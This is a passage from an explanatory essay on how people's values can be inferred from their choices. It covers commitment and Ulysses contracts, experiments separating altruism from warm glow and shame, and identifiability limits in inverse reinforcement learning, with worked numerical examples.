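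Carrera and colleagues show that quite ordinary uncertainty can lead people who expect self-control problems to reject commitment contracts. In one example, the cost of going to the gym is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the benefit at least a fifth of the time. Nobody who expects to give later benefits at least 80% of their full weight would then want any commitment contract. When uncertainty makes a contract unattractive, the contract is even worse for people who expect to have less self-control, because they would more often pay the penalty without changing what they do.

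Refusing a commitment contract is therefore much weaker evidence of what someone values than signing one. Many of the 89% of smokers who turned down the contract may have wanted to quit but expected a bad month. Even multifoliaterose might hesitate to press his transplant button if it also worked after he had children or after his chosen charity closed.

### Ulysses contracts

A Ulysses contract is a proposed form of self-binding in which a psychiatric patient authorises a doctor in advance to admit and treat them during a later episode, even if they refuse at the time. Schelling (1982) discusses the idea in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, drawing on an analysis by Rebecca Dresser. He calls it in some ways the epitome of his subject, but also an extreme method, because it means locking somebody up.

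A woman with bipolar disorder might sign such a contract while well, after several manic episodes in which she spent her savings and sent her doctor away. She knows much more about this choice than Anna does about dying for ten strangers. She has been manic and has had to live with the results, so her signature is unlikely to come from a failure to imagine what mania is like.

Her refusal during the next episode is harder to interpret. She may refuse because she is manic, which she foresaw and the contract covers. But she may also have learned since signing that the drug makes her hands shake too much for her to work, and someone in good health might refuse for the same reason. A doctor who treats every objection as a symptom will miss this. Another patient who declines to sign because she wants to be able to object to such side effects has not endorsed what she does when manic.

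People may also sign a contract because someone else wants them to. Schelling's main worry about legally binding vows is that employers, courts or spouses could demand them. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of prison if she agreed to sterilisation. A patient might sign because her husband threatens to leave or because the hospital will discharge her sooner. Her signature would then show how much she wants to keep her marriage or go home. The wish to please may have led some gym members to accept a pointless contract, and the pressure on a patient could be much greater.

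When Schelling was writing, American law did little to help people bind themselves. Someone could ask an institution to hold them but could not waive the right to leave, unless they were dangerous enough for the authorities to detain them anyway. He thought there might be room for cautious experiments. He also saw that any workable contract would need a way out for emergencies and genuine changes of mind, and that people would try to use it when they were merely tempted.

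### Which self has the authority?

Schelling begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but he begs them to stop. They burn him anyway, and he later shows no sign of resenting it.

Most people would side with the sailors. Schelling did too at first, and thought that in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he began to doubt that this proved anything, because a man risks little by approving of the iron when he is not about to feel it. Schelling asks whether the grateful patient would take back his thanks if the sailors told him that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment, in case they thought he wanted it done again.

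Schelling concludes that he can't tell whether an hour of extreme pain is worse than losing the rest of one's life, a comparison he finds as hard as weighing one person's pain against another person's life. When he sides with the Ahab who wants to live, he thinks he is choosing a side without having measured anything. He makes a similar admission about people who can't get out of bed. "I write only when I am awake," he says, so his writing leaves out the sleepy self's opinion. Interviewers who ask hypothetical questions have the same difficulty, since the people who answer them are nearly always calm, comfortable and awake.

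In everyday cases people usually give authority to the earlier self. If a man asks his friends before a party not to let him drive home, they refuse him the keys and expect to justify themselves to the sober man the next day. Schelling reports a possible explanation from the philosopher Jon Elster, who proposed that the planner is the authentic self because typically only one self plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which is absorbed in the present. But someone can plan well and still be wrong about what she values, as when a person with anorexia plans her meals with great care. Schelling also points out that the wrong self might act first, as it would if Mr Hyde signed a contract obliging Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house.

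The later self can claim to know more than the self who made the commitment. Schelling imagines asking a friend to promise to let him die in certain terrible circumstances, however much he begs to live. When the circumstances arrive, he pleads that he could not have known then what he knows now. He might be right, since he had never been in that condition, or he might be pleading out of terror, as he had warned his friend he would. Parfit's case of the Russian raises the same question of whether the later self knows better, though terror plays no part in it.

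A compromise is to trust whichever judgement a person still holds on reflection, once they have experienced both states and remember them fairly. The woman with bipolar disorder could come close to this if she renewed her contract after each episode, including episodes in which her doctor had enforced it. This seems the best of the three answers where it is available, because it doesn't assume that either the calm self or the suffering self is right. But people are also in a particular state when they reflect. Schelling describes a patient who begs to die every night and is relieved every noon that nobody listened. Perhaps everything looks worse to the patient at night, or perhaps by day the patient forgets how bad the night was. Schelling suggests that both selves may be authentic, in which case the problem is how to treat them fairly, and looking for the real one is a mistake.

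People's views on such cases also depend on how the case is described. Schelling found that when he described a patient as wanting to live at one time and to die at another, people sided with the wish to live. But many real patients can also be described as preferring death while dreading the process of dying. Under that description, the patient resembles Ahab, who has to get through something horrifying to reach the state he prefers, which suggests siding with the wish to die.

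### If Anna could sign

Suppose Anna could sign a contract tonight that would force her to die for ten strangers if the situation arose. In the invented population, one person in five puts the strangers first, and Anna's spoken yes raised the probability that she does only to 27%. Suppose also that half of the people with this value would sign, while the other half would refuse so they could stay free to respond to circumstances, and that 5% of the people without it would sign by mistake or to impress someone. Out of 100 people, 10 would sign and have the value, and 4 would sign without it. Anna's signature would then raise the probability that she has the value to 10/14, or about 71%. Her refusal would lower it only to 10/86, or about 12%.

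Anna's signature is better evidence than her spoken yes because she would be giving something up and saying what she wants to happen even if she later begs to be let off. But she might sign on the evening she watches the rescue film and regret it the next morning. Schelling mentions waiting periods and repeated readings as protection against impulsive decisions. An interviewer could similarly make the contract binding only if Anna signed again a month later. But she would still be safe both times she signed, as Schelling was when he approved of the hot iron.

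## Telling altruistic values from self-interested ones

Even if Anna signed her contract twice, an interviewer would not know why she wanted the ten strangers to live. She might care about them for their own sake, or she might dread the shame of having let them die. To find out, the interviewer needs to offer choices that she would make one way if her values were altruistic and another way if they were self-interested. It is easy to write questions that only seem to do this.

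### Two questions that test the same thing

In 2016 a member of LessWrong posted a pair of questions intended to separate three values: one's own survival, other people's survival, and the survival of at least somebody. Each question offers two actions with different chances:

| Question | Action | You survive, everyone else dies | Others survive, you die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10% | 20% | 70% |
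| 1 | B | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| 2 | D | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 2 | E | 10% | 25% | 65% |

According to the author's answer key, people who choose A and D value their own survival, people who choose A and E value the welfare of others, and people who choose B and E want somebody to survive, whoever it is.

To check this, let your own survival be worth 1 and the survival of others be worth r. A is then worth 0.10 + 0.20r and B is worth 0.15 + 0.10r, so A is better if r is above 0.5. D is worth 0.15 + 0.15r and E is worth 0.10 + 0.25r, so E is also better if r is above 0.5. Anyone with an r above 0.5 should therefore choose A and E, and anyone with an r below 0.5 should choose B and D.

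The answer key is therefore wrong. Someone who values only their own survival has an r of 0 and should choose B and D, which give them a 15% chance of surviving instead of 10%. Someone who doesn't mind who survives has an r of 1 and should choose A and E, as should someone who cares only about others. No constant r explains choosing A and D, or B and E, unless r is exactly 0.5, which makes the person indifferent every time.

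A third question can separate the three values. Let F give you a 30% chance of surviving and others a 10% chance, while G gives you 5% and others 20%. F is worth 0.30 + 0.10r and G is worth 0.05 + 0.20r, so G is better only if r is above 2.5. Together with question 2, this gives four possible results:

| Answers | What they imply about r |
|---|---|
| D and F | below 0.5 |
| E and F | between 0.5 and 2.5 |
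| E and G | above 2.5 |
| D and G | no constant r fits |

The egoist now chooses D and F, the person who wants somebody to survive chooses E and F, and the person who cares only about others chooses E and G.

In general, if an action lowers your own chance of survival by a and raises the chance for others by b, choosing it implies that r is at least a/b. An interviewer can pick a and b so that this threshold falls between the values of r they want to tell apart. The person who wrote the questions mentions a much more lopsided trade, in which someone lets the chance for others fall from 10% to 9.999% so that their own rises from 5% to 85%. They gain 80 percentage points and others lose 0.001, so accepting the trade implies only that r is below 80,000, and even someone who values other people's survival far above their own could accept it.

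### Why the right threshold is not enough

Suppose Anna cares only about herself, but thinks being the last person alive would be worse than death. She will choose whichever action makes her less likely to survive alone, which means A, E and G. Someone who cares only about others would choose the same three. The interviewer could tell them apart by offering two actions that would both kill the person choosing, one of which gives others a 20% chance of survival and the other 10%. The altruist would choose 20%, while Anna would be indifferent. To identify someone's values, the interviewer needs to offer choices that people with those values would make differently from people with any other values he hasn't ruled out, including values he didn't think of at first.

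He also needs to know what Anna believes. The author asked readers to assume that there is no evidence of an afterlife, alien intelligence or parallel worlds. If Anna expects to go to heaven, she has little to lose by dying, and she might choose G without caring much about anyone else. A learner that didn't account for her belief would overestimate her r.

To show altruism, Anna's choice must also bring her no benefit from other people, such as a returned favour from a stranger or admiration from friends. The author asked readers not to publish their answers, because people disapprove of those who put themselves first. But Anna may still enjoy the thought of her own generosity, even if her answer is private. This satisfaction, called warm glow, is also self-interested.

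Suppose she gives £x to a stranger who also receives £F from somebody else. She values each pound the stranger ends up with at w, and gets warm glow worth g from each pound she gives. Including the £x she loses, the result is worth

w(x + F) + gx − x = (w + g − 1)x + wF.

Her choice of x does not affect wF, so whether she gives depends only on w + g. If the sum is 1.2, she will give whether w is 1.2 and she feels no warm glow, or g is 1.2 and she doesn't care what happens to the stranger. Watching her make more gifts of the same kind would not help a learner distinguish these cases. The learner needs situations in which the stranger's gain and Anna's contribution to it vary separately.

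### Giving at different prices

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and another person, who has no say. The two are usually anonymous, which makes return favours unlikely. But a player who splits £10 equally may care about the other person or just dislike unequal shares.

James Andreoni and John Miller dealt with this in *Giving According to GARP*, published in 2002, by varying the price of giving. Suppose Anna has 60 tokens, and a token may be worth more to one person than to the other. How many she gives away depends on her aim:

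| Anna's aim | Token worth 1 to her, 3 to the other person | Token worth 3 to her, 1 to the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Most money for herself | 0 | 0 |
| Equal amounts | 15 | 45 |
| Most money in total | 60 | 0 |

An observer who saw only the second kind of choice could not distinguish an egoist from someone who wants the largest total, whereas the first kind distinguishes all three.

Andreoni and Miller gave 176 students a series of such choices and checked whether their answers satisfied the axioms that economists apply to shopping. Only 18 students violated the axioms, and 15 of those did so only slightly. About 23% of the students always kept everything, 14% always equalised the amounts and 6% always maximised the total. The rest followed none of these patterns exactly, but each came closer to one than to the others.

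Most people's giving fits a consistent ranking of what they and the other person receive. This is good evidence against the idea that generosity is just confusion, but it doesn't show why people give. A student who always equalised the amounts might care about the other person, or might want to think of herself as fair.

### How many people are selfish?

In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) looked for people who would give up nothing for a stranger. They had 300 American adults complete lists of choices and analysed the 267 who seemed to be paying attention. In one list, a participant might choose between $18 for a stranger and an amount for herself that rose from $0 in steps of $1. If she took $1 for herself over $18 for the stranger, she valued a dollar for the stranger less than an eighteenth as much as a dollar for herself.

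Some of the lists involved lotteries and others involved delayed payments. Agranov and colleagues classified people as selfish in one of these areas if they preferred even the smallest payment to themselves in at least two of six questions. By this standard, 20% were selfish about lotteries and 12% about delayed payments. The shares depend on the cutoff, and the paper's counts imply roughly the following:

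| Selfish answers required | Lotteries | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 27% | 16% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 20% | 12% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 15% | 10% |

Neither one nor four is obviously the right cutoff for classifying someone as a selfish type. A single careless answer can be enough with a cutoff of one, while a cutoff of four excludes someone who refuses to give half the time.

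Who counts as selfish also depends on whether the questions involve risk or delay. The study classified 54 people as selfish about lotteries and 31 as selfish about delayed payments, but only 28 were selfish about both. Nearly half of those who gave nothing in the lottery questions were more generous when the payments involved delay. Risk may have given them an excuse not to give. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Christine Exley in which people gave less to a charity when its payment was riskier. The stakes were also low, because only one participant in five received a bonus, and that bonus depended on a single choice. Larger sums might have revealed more selfish people.

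Other lists offered two options that both paid the stranger, such as a sure amount or a lottery. Like Anna's spoken yes, these choices cost the participant nothing, and Agranov and colleagues point out that a completely selfish person has no incentive to make them carefully. But the selfish participants' answers did not stand out. For lotteries with a 50% chance of winning, half of the selfish participants seemed more cautious with their own money than with the stranger's, a third seemed less cautious, and the rest treated the two alike. More than half of the other participants also seemed more cautious with their own money. A learner given only these choices might describe in detail how selfish people want strangers to handle risk, but miss that they would not give up a dollar for a stranger.

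### Paying to leave quietly

A person may also share money because someone is waiting to see what they do. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested this in *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006). Participants first decided how to divide $10 with someone in another room. The experimenters then offered them $9 to leave the game. If they left, the other person would get nothing and never learn about the game.

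Nobody who cared only about the two amounts of money should have accepted $9 to leave the game. An egoist could stay and keep $10, and someone a little more generous could stay, keep $9 and give $1. But 11 of the 40 participants left. In a second experiment, 9 of 21 left, compared with only 1 of 24 when the other person would never learn about the game whether or not the participant left. Most of those who left were apparently paying to avoid disappointing someone or being thought mean.

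*Ashamed to Be Selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012) models people like this. A person first chooses a menu in private, then chooses from that menu in front of the recipient. She feels shame if her choice falls short of the most socially approved option on the menu. Suppose Anna values £10 for herself at 10 and an equal split at 5, and shame would subtract 8 if she kept everything when she could have shared. With both options on the menu, keeping everything is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so she shares and gets 5. If the menu contains only "keep everything", she feels no shame and gets 10. She would therefore accept £9 to leave the two-option game.

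Suppose Beth values keeping everything at 10 and an equal split at 12, because she wants the other person to have some of the money. She also shares, but she would be worse off without the option to share, so she would refuse the £9. Anna and Beth make the same choice in the dictator game but choose differently between menus.

Other motives also affect which menus people want. Someone who takes pride in giving may want a selfish option to be available, because turning it down makes the gift more admirable, while someone who wants to give but might be tempted not to would rather not have that option. Kota Saito modeled both motives in *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness* (2015). He showed that, if his axioms hold, a person's choices between menus determine separate numbers for altruism, pride, shame and the temptation to be selfish.

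### Norma's wish

The method works for Anna because she feels no shame when she chooses the menu. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) discusses an example from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in which the method fails. Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always divides it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and she fervently wishes that someone else would decide for her and give her everything.

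An observer might try to discover this by letting Norma hand the decision to someone who is certain to give her all the money. She would refuse, because she would know that she could have shared and had arranged not to, and would feel as guilty as if she had kept the money herself. Using Anna's figures, sharing is worth 5 to Norma, and keeping everything is worth 2 whether she does it directly or through someone else. Having all the money would be worth 10 to her only if it arrived without any decision by her. Beth, who really wants her friend to have half, would make all the same choices.

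The same problem arises whenever Norma chooses from a set of options, because all the outcomes she compares include having had those options. If having them made every outcome better or worse by the same amount, she would still choose the same one, so her choices can't show how any of the outcomes compares with having had no choice. An observer can ask her whether she wants to have the choice, but then she is choosing again. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding further stages does not help. Whatever someone chooses at each stage, and whatever we suppose they would like to be given, some pattern of guilt or pride across the stages makes the two consistent. We can avoid this problem with Saito's numbers or Dillenberger and Sadowski's menus only by assuming where the feelings arise, and data about choices can't test that assumption.

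Bernheim and colleagues propose combining people's choices with reports of their feelings. They asked people to rate seven reactions to each option, including guilt, pride, financial satisfaction and a sense of fairness. They then used people's choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered. If Norma's choices show that she cares a lot about avoiding guilt, and she reports no guilt when someone else gives her the money, the method can show that she would prefer to have someone else give it to her.

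They tried this with 2,740 people online. In one game, a participant could take $4 and leave the other person nothing, or take $2 and leave 50 cents. In other cases a computer decided, and the other person learned that the participant was not responsible. On average, people valued a selfish division $1.03 more when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. For a more equal division, the difference was only $0.37. So people's own choices overstated how much they would want someone else to choose the more equal division for them.

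People like Norma still seem to be a minority. The standard method, which relies on the feelings people report about their own choices, overstated the share who were better off with the more equal division by 7% to a little over 15%, depending on the game. If 60 people in 100 would be better off when someone else chose that division, the standard method would give a figure of about 64 to 69.

The team also offered some participants a quiet exit. Playing one of the games was worth $4.11 on average, judging by how much money it took to make people leave, compared with $5.01 in the estimate based on feelings. The gap was about the same in a second game, and there was no clear difference in a third. The gaps arose partly because having an exit made the other options less attractive. In a separate survey, people expected to feel worse if they deliberately avoided a charity collector than if they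 happened to miss one, as Norma would.

This method depends on people reporting their feelings consistently. It also assumes that people ultimately want only to be in certain states of mind. Bernheim and colleagues note that this doesn't imply that everyone is selfish, because a state of mind can depend on what happens to others. But the assumption blurs the distinction between wanting a stranger to be safe and wanting to feel that he is. Someone who wants the stranger to be safe would choose to save him even if she would afterwards believe, wrongly, that he had died. None of the seven ratings would explain that choice.

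### Warm glow and a child's books

A learner could separate warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, from concern for results by watching what people do when someone else helps. If Anna wants a child to have books, she has less reason to buy them once a charity has done so, but the charity's gift can't replace her own if she wants the satisfaction of giving.

Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie used this idea in *Why Do People Give?* (2017). They matched each participant with a child whose family had suffered a house fire. A foundation gave a fixed amount towards books for the child, and only that participant could add to it. In one version, the participant had $46 and the foundation gave $4. In another, the participant had $40 and the foundation gave $10. The total was $50 both times, so someone who cared only about how much the child received and how much they kept themselves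 would choose the same split, giving $6 less in the second version. Someone who also enjoyed giving would cut their gift by less.

When the foundation raised its gift by $6, participants reduced their own gifts by about 97% of that amount on average. When the foundation was already giving much more, and raised its gift from $28 to $34, they reduced theirs by about 82% of the increase. We would expect this difference if people give out of both altruism and warm glow. Concern for the child dominates when the child has few books, but it weakens as the child gets more, while giving a book remains satisfying. The researchers concluded that warm glow was weak and that altruism explained most of the giving.

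Comparing people's own choices with a computer's gives some evidence that warm glow isn't the main reason for sharing. If it were, people should value an equal division more when they chose it themselves than when the computer chose it, but they valued it slightly less. Bernheim and colleagues found that this difference was no longer clear when people knew which option the computer had turned down, but even then, people didn't appear to value the division more for having chosen it.

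Neither experiment excludes every self-interested motive. Someone who gives to stop feeling sad about a child without books also cares only about the total, because the sadness goes away no matter who buys the books. She would reduce her gift by the full $6, just as an altruist would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need to offer another way to stop feeling sad, such as never hearing about the child again.

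### A learner with two weights

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, describe a learner that estimates how much a person cares about their own payoff and about someone else's. It starts with a probability for every possible pair of weights. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that a person with those weights would have chosen as they did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The chance of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

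1 / (1 + e^(−(U₁ − U₂)/τ)),

where U₁ and U₂ are the values of the options to that person and τ is the amount of noise in their choices.

Suppose Anna can have 4 points and give a stranger 5, or have 5 points and give the stranger 1. If she gives her own points a weight of 1 and the stranger's a weight of 0, the generous option is worth 4 to her and the other is worth 5. With τ at 1, she would choose the generous option 27% of the time. If she gives the stranger's points a weight of 0.5 instead, the options are worth 6.5 and 5.5, and she would choose the generous one 73% of the time. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for the stranger's weight being 0 or 0.5 would raise the probability that it is 0.5 to 73% after one generous choice, and to over 99% after five. If τ were 3, the same five choices would raise it only to about 84%.

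Stanley and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations with 945 pairs of artificial players. Near the end of 24 rounds, the learner's estimates of altruism correlated with the true values at about 0.93 to 0.95 when choices had little noise, and 0.80 to 0.84 when they had a lot.

They then fitted the choices of 73 students who played with one another. The payoffs varied at random, which helped to separate concern for the other person from a dislike of inequality. Without enough variety, the two are easy to confuse. If Anna cares only about her own payoff x but dislikes being ahead of the stranger's payoff y, her utility might be

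x − 0.3(x − y) = 0.7x + 0.3y.

As long as she is ahead of the stranger, she behaves exactly like someone who puts a weight of 0.3 on the stranger's payoff. Their choices differ only when she is behind.

On average, the students put a weight of 0.68 on their own payoff, 0.05 on the other person's, and 0.26 on avoiding being ahead. So they were generous mostly towards people who had less than they did. A third of them seemed to prefer that the other person get less, though some of these results may be noise.

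Stanley and colleagues also report that the typical student cared roughly nine times as much about their own payoff as about a stranger's. That figure is an average of ratios for just 30 students with positive weights on both, and a few people with very small weights on others can raise such an average a lot. For example, ratios of 2, 3 and 22 average 9. The same 30 students put an average of about 76% of their combined weight on themselves, which is closer to three to one. Even that may overstate their altruism, because the students knew they might meet the same partner again and could have been generous to earn favours.

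### When noise looks like altruism

A learner can also mistake noisy choices for altruism. Suppose Anna is completely selfish but makes noisy choices, with τ at 3. She will choose the generous option in the example about 42% of the time. A learner that assumes τ is 1 expects a selfish person to choose it only 27% of the time, and can explain the extra generosity only by giving the stranger's points a weight of 1/6. It would wrongly conclude that Anna cares about the stranger a sixth as much as about herself.

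*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) reports evidence of such a mistake from a laboratory experiment with 300 people, who chose repeatedly between a payment to themselves and a payment to someone else. One group saw the amounts, while the other saw sums to work out, such as 4 + 3 instead of 7. The people who had to add responded less to changes in the amounts and chose the payment to the other person significantly more often.

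Having to do arithmetic might make people kinder, perhaps because they fall back on a habit of sharing. To test this, Witzig had the same people judge which of two quantities was larger, using the same numbers but with no payments to anyone else. Having to do arithmetic shifted their answers in a similar way. Witzig argues that people who can't read an amount clearly rely on what they expect it to be, and that they expected the other person's amount to be larger. If so, at least part of the apparent altruism came from misjudging the numbers.

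An experimenter can measure noise separately by including choices in which only the participant's own payoff differs. If Anna sometimes takes 4 points over 5 when the stranger gets 3 either way, concern for the stranger can't be the reason. The survival questions allow a rougher check. If one person in five answers the D-or-E and F-or-G questions at random, these people will add about 5% of the group to each of the four possible pairs of answers. The 5% who choose D and G will stand out because no constant r fits their answers, but the 5% who choose E and G will look like the most altruistic people in the group.

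## What learning algorithms can and cannot recover

The learner that estimated how much Anna cares about a stranger could treat each of her choices separately, because each choice gave out its points immediately. But most actions matter mainly because of what they lead to. Anna puts on her running shoes to go for a run, and a learner that ignored the run would misunderstand her.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses sequences of people's actions to infer what they want. Engineers use it when they can't write down what a machine should aim for but can show it what people do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell and show that economists had independently developed very similar mathematics. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips from Google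 Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

### From a walk to a value

The method has four steps:

1. List candidate rewards. Each candidate gives a number to everything that might happen to the person.
2. Choose a model of how someone with a given reward would act, including how they plan and how often they slip.
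3. For each candidate, calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that such a person would have done what the observed person did.
4. Use these likelihoods to update the candidates' probabilities, just as the learner did when estimating Anna's altruism.

The second step usually assumes that people choose the best option apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced this assumption with a model of people who discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs. Without such a model, they point out, an algorithm may infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit simply likes smoking.

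In one example, Alice is looking for lunch and can go to a vegetarian cafe or to either of two identical donut shops. She takes the shortest road to the cafe, passes the farther donut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she should have gone to the nearer shop.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the nearer donut shop is 2 minutes from where she starts, the further one is 3 minutes away, and the cafe is 5 minutes away. Alice discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in minutes, and doesn't foresee that she will be tempted. A donut is worth 5 to her, and the learner considers three possible values for lunch at the cafe, each equally likely at first. With the formula that the learner used for the stranger's points, and τ at 0.5, the calculation is:

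| Value of the cafe | Chance she takes the cafe road | Chance she then enters the donut shop | Chance of both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | almost 100% | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 66% | 88% | 58% | 63% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The middle value fits best because Alice has to value the cafe enough to head down the road towards it, but not so much that she can walk past the donuts. If she made no random mistakes, the cafe would have to be worth between two and three times as much to her as a donut.

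That range depends on how steeply she discounts. If the weight is 1/(1 + kt) and k is 0.5, the cafe must be worth between 1.75 and 2 times as much as a donut. If k is 2, the range is 2.2 to 5 times. If k is 0.25 or less, no value explains the walk unless she made a mistake. The learner therefore has to infer Alice's discounting and her tastes together. Evans and colleagues' program did this, and also inferred how noisy her choices were, what she believed, and whether she foresaw her own temptation.

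A second character, Beth, goes to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop on the main road. The program can explain the detour as a way to avoid a temptation she knows she would give in to. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there, unaware that it was closed, and then settled for the cafe.

In one example, the same person eats donuts on two days and takes the long route to the cafe on the third. Evans and colleagues report that their program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A program based on consistent discounting inferred that the person prefers donuts, which meant treating the third day as a mistake. The 0.59 partly reflects the program's starting assumptions, because the probability rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy choices less likely at the start.

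Fifty people also saw the three days, and 27 of them (54%) thought the person preferred the cafe. This figure is a share of people, so it isn't comparable to the 59%, which is a probability. If all 50 people had been 59% sure of the cafe, all 50 would have chosen it. If everyone had guessed, 27 could easily have chosen it.

The other experiments give better evidence that people reason this way. Explanations that involved temptation got the highest ratings from 120 people who had already seen the character choose the cafe twice. Other people, who had not seen those choices, explained the walks in their own words and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the walks only if the values lie in a narrow range.

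Even perfect agreement with human judges would show only that the program makes the same assumptions about people as they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner needs some such assumptions, but shared assumptions can still be wrong about Alice. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted researchers to find a better standard than human judgement.

### What unlimited observation leaves open

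The program's estimate of Alice's tastes was uncertain partly because it had so little data on her. Some uncertainty would remain with any amount of data, even if the program had an exact model of how she discounts and how noisy her choices are.

Suppose Anna can go to the dentist or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0 to her. If she goes, she will have healthy teeth next year, and she discounts exponentially, giving next year 0.9 of the weight of this year. If she hates the visit (−8) and values healthy teeth (10), going is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. If she instead quite enjoys the visit (1) and doesn't care about her teeth (0), going is also worth 1, so she will go equally often in both cases.

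Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved how much freedom generally remains in choosing a reward that fits a person's behaviour. If an environment has 10 situations with three possible actions in each, a reward consists of 30 numbers. Knowing exactly how often the person takes each action provides only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The learner can choose any overall value for each of the 10 situations, and exactly one reward will fit both those values and the person's behaviour.

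While nothing changes, the learner can predict Anna's behaviour equally well with either explanation. But if a new mouthwash made check-ups unnecessary, Anna would stay at home if she hates the dentist and keep going under the other explanation. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards which explain the same behaviour can give different predictions in a new environment, though they also cite work showing that some predictions hold for every reward that fits. This matters to economists, who often want to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the very high tax on new cars has changed so little that economists can't use past data to learn what a lower tax would do.

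Observing Anna after the mouthwash arrives would also tell the learner which explanation was right. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can determine the reward, apart from a constant added to everything, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. Two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can be enough too. Suppose Ben has the same rewards as Anna but gives next year only half the weight of this year, and the learner works out from his choices that going is worth −3 to him. If the visit is worth a and healthy teeth are worth b, then

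a + 0.9b = 1 and a + 0.5b = −3.

Subtracting gives 0.4b = 4, so b is 10 and a is −8. They both hate the dentist. A later paper, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives an exact test for whether two environments differ enough for the method to work.

The calculation depends on knowing the 0.9 and the 0.5. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study people who share a reward but look ahead by different, unknown amounts, and find that more rewards then fit their behavior. The calculation also assumes that Anna and Ben have the same rewards. A learner can avoid that assumption by observing Anna twice, but then her values have to stay the same between the two observations. If she comes to care more about her teeth, the learner will solve two equations that describe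 different values.

### Visiting an aunt on Monday or Thursday

Cao and colleagues assume exponential discounting, while Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can recover from someone who discounts in another way. The answer matters if an assistant should help people do what they would choose without their special preference for the present.

Suppose that on Monday Anna can visit her aunt for an hour that day, or promise to spend the whole of Thursday with her. She discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days, so Thursday has a weight of 1/4. She usually chooses Thursday. Here are two explanations:

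| | Hour on Monday | Whole of Thursday | Thursday's value as seen on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the visits | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| She dreads the visits | −8 | −28 | −7 |

In both cases Thursday is better by 1, so Anna chooses it equally often. Suppose an assistant wants to know what she would choose if she discounted exponentially by 0.9 a day. Thursday's weight would be about 0.73. If she enjoys the visits, Thursday would be worth about 8.7, well above 2. If she dreads them, it would be worth about −20, and she should visit on Monday. Because her choices are the same in both cases, the assistant can predict them perfectly and still not know which day to book.

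Letting Anna stay at home doesn't settle whether she enjoys the visits or dreads them. If staying at home is worth 0, she will choose it if she dreads the visits. But if she dreads them and also feels so guilty about neglecting her aunt that staying at home is worth −10, then all three options are worth 10 less than they would be if she enjoyed the visits and felt no guilt, so she makes the same choices in both cases. Economists often deal with this problem by assuming that they know the reward of one option in each situation, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous".

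Skalse and Abate prove two general results (theorems 8 and 9) about noisy versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated people who considered joining a gym. Both results apply to environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. The learning algorithm observes someone who discounts in one way and must predict how she would behave if she discounted in another.

Theorem 8 shows that if the two ways of discounting give different weights to at least one delay that could occur in an environment with that many situations, there is an environment where the learner can't succeed. In that environment, whatever the person's true reward is, some other reward would lead to the same behaviour with her actual discounting but different behaviour with the other kind. If her actual discounting isn't exponential, the two rewards can have different best plans for an exponential discounter, as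 they do for Anna and her aunt.

Theorem 9 gives the same conclusion for nearly every environment. The person's actions must affect her chance of reaching at least one situation before the end, and the two ways of discounting must give the next step different weights relative to the present. Anna gives the next day a weight of 1/2, so the theorem applies if the assistant wants to know what she would do with a daily discount factor of 0.9. It doesn't apply if the factor is 0.5, because the weights for the next day are then equal. Theorem 8 still applies in that case, because the weights for two days ahead are 1/3 and 1/4.

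Neither theorem shows that the rival reward is plausible. A learner that starts with a low probability that a person dreads their aunt will conclude that Anna enjoys the visits, and may well be right. But this conclusion comes from its initial assumptions, and more Mondays of the same kind won't correct it if it is wrong.

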